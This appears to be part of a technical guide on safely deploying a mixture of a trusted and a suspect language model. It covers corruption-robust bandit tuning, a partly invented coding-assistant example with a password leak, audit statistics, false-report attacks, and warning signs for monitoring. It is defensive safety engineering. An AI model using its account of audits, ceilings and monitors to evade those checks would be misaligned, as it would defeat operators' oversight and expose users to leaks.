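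### Learn from ratings that are partly false

Conservative UCB assumes honest ratings with random noise. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) warns that an attacker can make standard algorithms of this type choose a worse option permanently once the total falsification in the ratings grows faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) presents a method for data that is mostly genuine but partly corrupted, for example by click fraud or fake reviews. It measures the attack by C, the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker makes to any option's rating in that round. If ratings are between 0 and 1, 100 fake ratings give a C of at most 100.

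The starting point is an algorithm that drops an option once its plausible range lies wholly below another's. A few fake ratings at the beginning can make it drop the best option permanently. If the operator knows C, the total distortion from fake ratings, they can prevent this by widening each range by C/n in both directions, where n is the option's number of ratings. This slows learning a lot. With C at 100 and a true difference of 0.02 between two presets, the widening alone keeps their ranges overlapping until each preset has about 10,000 ratings.

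If C is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm at different speeds. Each copy handles about half as many answers as the one before, so it receives about half as many fake ratings. A copy that handles 1 answer in 128 would receive fewer than one of the 100 fake ratings on average. When a slower copy drops an option, all the faster ones drop it too. Regret grows in proportion to C, and they prove that an algorithm that learns quickly from honest data can't do fundamentally better.

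However, their bound also multiplies C by the number of options and divides it by the difference between them, so a difference of 0.02 multiplies each fake rating's effect on the bound by 50. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) removed that division. Its algorithm, BARBAR, works in increasingly long periods and uses the ratings from each period to set its choices in the next. It never drops an option completely, so a preset that lost out because of fake ratings can recover. The attack then adds about K · C to the ordinary regret, where K is the number of options. But the constants are large, and with three presets, 100,000 answers and 95% confidence, the first period alone takes about 28,000 answers.

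An additive increase in regret has since become the standard benchmark, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026). The bounds of Lykouris and of Gupta assume that the attacker doesn't know which option the program has just picked. A user who can recognise the suspect model's style breaks that assumption. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) covers this stronger attacker. EXP3 divides by the chance of picking a preset, which magnifies fake ratings of rarely used presets, and this attacker can exploit that. The paper's algorithm avoids the division and keeps the increase in regret roughly proportional to C, but the operator has to know C in advance.

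None of these methods helps if honest users prefer flattery. Nearly every rating would then count as false, C would grow with the number of answers, and the bounds would become meaningless. The methods are useful for choosing among weights below a ceiling, but not for justifying the ceiling.

### A deployment from start to finish

This example uses a coding assistant that mixes two models like the CodeLlama pair that Li and colleagues tested. The copying and programming scores below are theirs, while the ratings, reports, dates and audit counts are invented for illustration.

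The operator wants no eight-token matches with known protected code. At a temperature of 0.2, Li and colleagues found no matches when the weight α was 0.4, but 0.024 matches per continuation when it was 0.6, so the operator caps α at 0.4. The temperature has to stay at 0.2, because a few matches appeared with α at 0.4 when the temperature was 0.5. The operator starts α at 0.2.

Each week, the service compares the ratings at two neighbouring weights and moves the log-odds of α by up to 0.2. Suppose users prefer the higher weight every time. The middle columns give the published results at the tested weight nearest to the value α would have without a ceiling.

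| Week | α without a ceiling | Eight-token matches | Pass@10 | α with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.470 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.478 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.024 | 0.485 | 0.40 |
| 14 | 0.80 | 0.115 | 0.499 | 0.40 |

By week 14, the assistant solves about 2 fewer programming problems in 100 because of the ceiling, but the ceiling prevents all the measured copying. Without it, users see every step as an improvement.

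The program must apply the ceiling to the stored log-odds, not just to the weight it uses. Otherwise the log-odds keep growing after the weight reaches the ceiling. By week 20 they would be 2.61, and if users then changed their minds, α would stay at 0.40 for another 15 weeks.

In week 8, a developer reports that the assistant wrote somebody's real password into a configuration file. The operator confirms this from the service's logs, and the suspect model gave the password a far higher probability than the trusted one did. One bad rating among thousands would hardly affect the tuning, so the harm signal has to override the tuning. The operator sets α to 0 that day.

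The ceiling didn't prevent the leak because the tests used to set it covered only copied code. In a different pair of models, Li and colleagues found that a weight of 0.4 still left 64% of the leakage of personal details. The operator therefore writes 3,000 prompts that invite the assistant to reveal passwords, and decides that fewer than 1 in 1,000 may succeed. At an α of 0.4, 21 prompts succeed, and at 0.2, none do. The operator sets the new ceiling at 0.2 and restarts tuning from 0.1. If the ratings still favour the suspect model, α reaches the new ceiling in five weeks.

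Four months later, the operator considers raising the ceiling to 0.3. The assistant wrote its answers since then at 0.2 or below, so the harmless ones don't show whether 0.3 is safe. The operator therefore audits the assistant at 0.3 on 3,000 prompts that weren't used in the tuning, without showing the answers to users.

The looser of two rules for reading the result is conformal risk control, which adds one imaginary failure to the count and limits only the average harm. *CORA* (2026) uses this rule in a safety check for agents that operate phone apps. The stricter rule requires the 95% upper limit on the true rate to meet the target.

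| Harmful answers in 3,000 | Rate with one added failure (per 1,000) | 95% upper limit (per 1,000) | Decision under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Raise the ceiling |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.6 | Keep it |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.1 | Keep it |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.6 | Keep it |

The first rule allows up to two harmful answers, and the second allows none. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) recommends the stricter rule when a single failure is serious and there is enough test data. A leaked password is serious, so the operator uses the stricter rule. The audit finds one harmful answer, so the ceiling stays at 0.2.

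Repeating the audit every month until it passes would be a mistake. If the true rate were 1.1 per 1,000, slightly over the limit, each audit would have a 3.7% chance of passing, and at least one of twelve would have a 36% chance. An operator who plans twelve audits can divide the 5% error probability among them, but each audit then needs about 5,500 prompts with no harmful answers.

If the supplier updates the suspect model, these results no longer apply. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) deals with the same problem in robots that ask for help when they are likely to fail. After each update to the robot's memory, the old threshold for asking no longer guarantees the target failure rate, so the method draws fresh test cases and sets a new threshold. For the coding assistant, going back to the starting weight of 0.1 limits the exposure, but the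 tests behind that weight also used the old model. It is safest to run the trusted model alone until the new pair has passed its tests. If the trusted model changed, the operator also has to check again that it is free of the harm.

### Where the procedure can fail

The main weakness of a ceiling, as the password leak shows, is that it covers only harms somebody thought to test. Adding a divergence budget helps because it doesn't require a list of harms, although a budget large enough for useful answers may still let a password through. Reviewers can also find harms that nobody has named by reading the answers with the highest log-ratios.

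A strict decrease rule lets hostile users disable the suspect model. Suppose attackers send 100 false reports a week, and reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of them. Each week then has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful shutdown. To climb back from 0.1 to 0.2, α needs five weeks in a row without a shutdown, and the chance of that is under 1%. A competitor could keep the assistant close to the trusted model's quality at almost no cost.

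Reviewers can check the logs to reject reports of answers the assistant never wrote. An attacker could also paste a password into the prompt, ask the assistant to repeat it, and report the answer. Both models would then give the password a high probability, so the suspect model isn't the cause. While reviewers are checking, the operator can set α to 0 for similar requests only. Reviewers should still count uncertain cases as harmful, because a wrongful decrease in α lowers quality somewhat for a few weeks, while a missed leak may do lasting damage to somebody else.

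Under a geometric mixture, halving α after each harm can reduce the harm by much more or less than half. When Li and colleagues lowered α from 0.8 to 0.4 at a temperature of 0.2, planted insults fell by 86% but leaked personal details fell by only 29%. The effect depends on the trusted model. Suppose the suspect model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.95 and there is one alternative token. The same halving cuts the harmful token's probability from 0.81 to 0.17 if the trusted model gives it 0.01, but only from 0.90 to 0.66 if the trusted model gives it 0.30. A decrease should therefore lower α to a value that has passed a test for that harm, or to zero if no value has.

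### Signs of trouble

A ceiling that passed its tests can become unsafe without any change to the models, because users start asking different things. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) treats the risk at a given threshold as something that varies over time, and monitors it throughout deployment. For a mixture, the operator can watch for these signs:

| Sign | Possible cause | Response |
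|---|---|---|
| Ratings rise while audit results worsen | Users reward something harmful | Lower α and stop tuning until an audit passes |
| α stays at its ceiling | Users want more of the suspect model than the tests allow | Keep the ceiling and check the preference with a test that doesn't depend on ratings |
| More answers have very high log-ratios | The suspect model is reciting, or users are trying to make it recite | Review those answers first |
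| Ratings shift suddenly, mostly from new accounts | Manipulation | Freeze α and compare with ratings from older accounts |
| Harm reports stop after α rises | The reporting system has broken, or reviewers have fallen behind | Send known harmful answers through the system |
| The two models' predictions diverge more than before | A supplier changed a model, or the prompts have changed | Return to the starting weight and repeat the tests |

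The second sign is easy to ignore because users are happy and nothing has gone wrong yet. In the coding example, α had been at its ceiling for three weeks when the password leaked. By then the ratings no longer affected the weight, and the only protection was a set of tests that didn't cover passwords.
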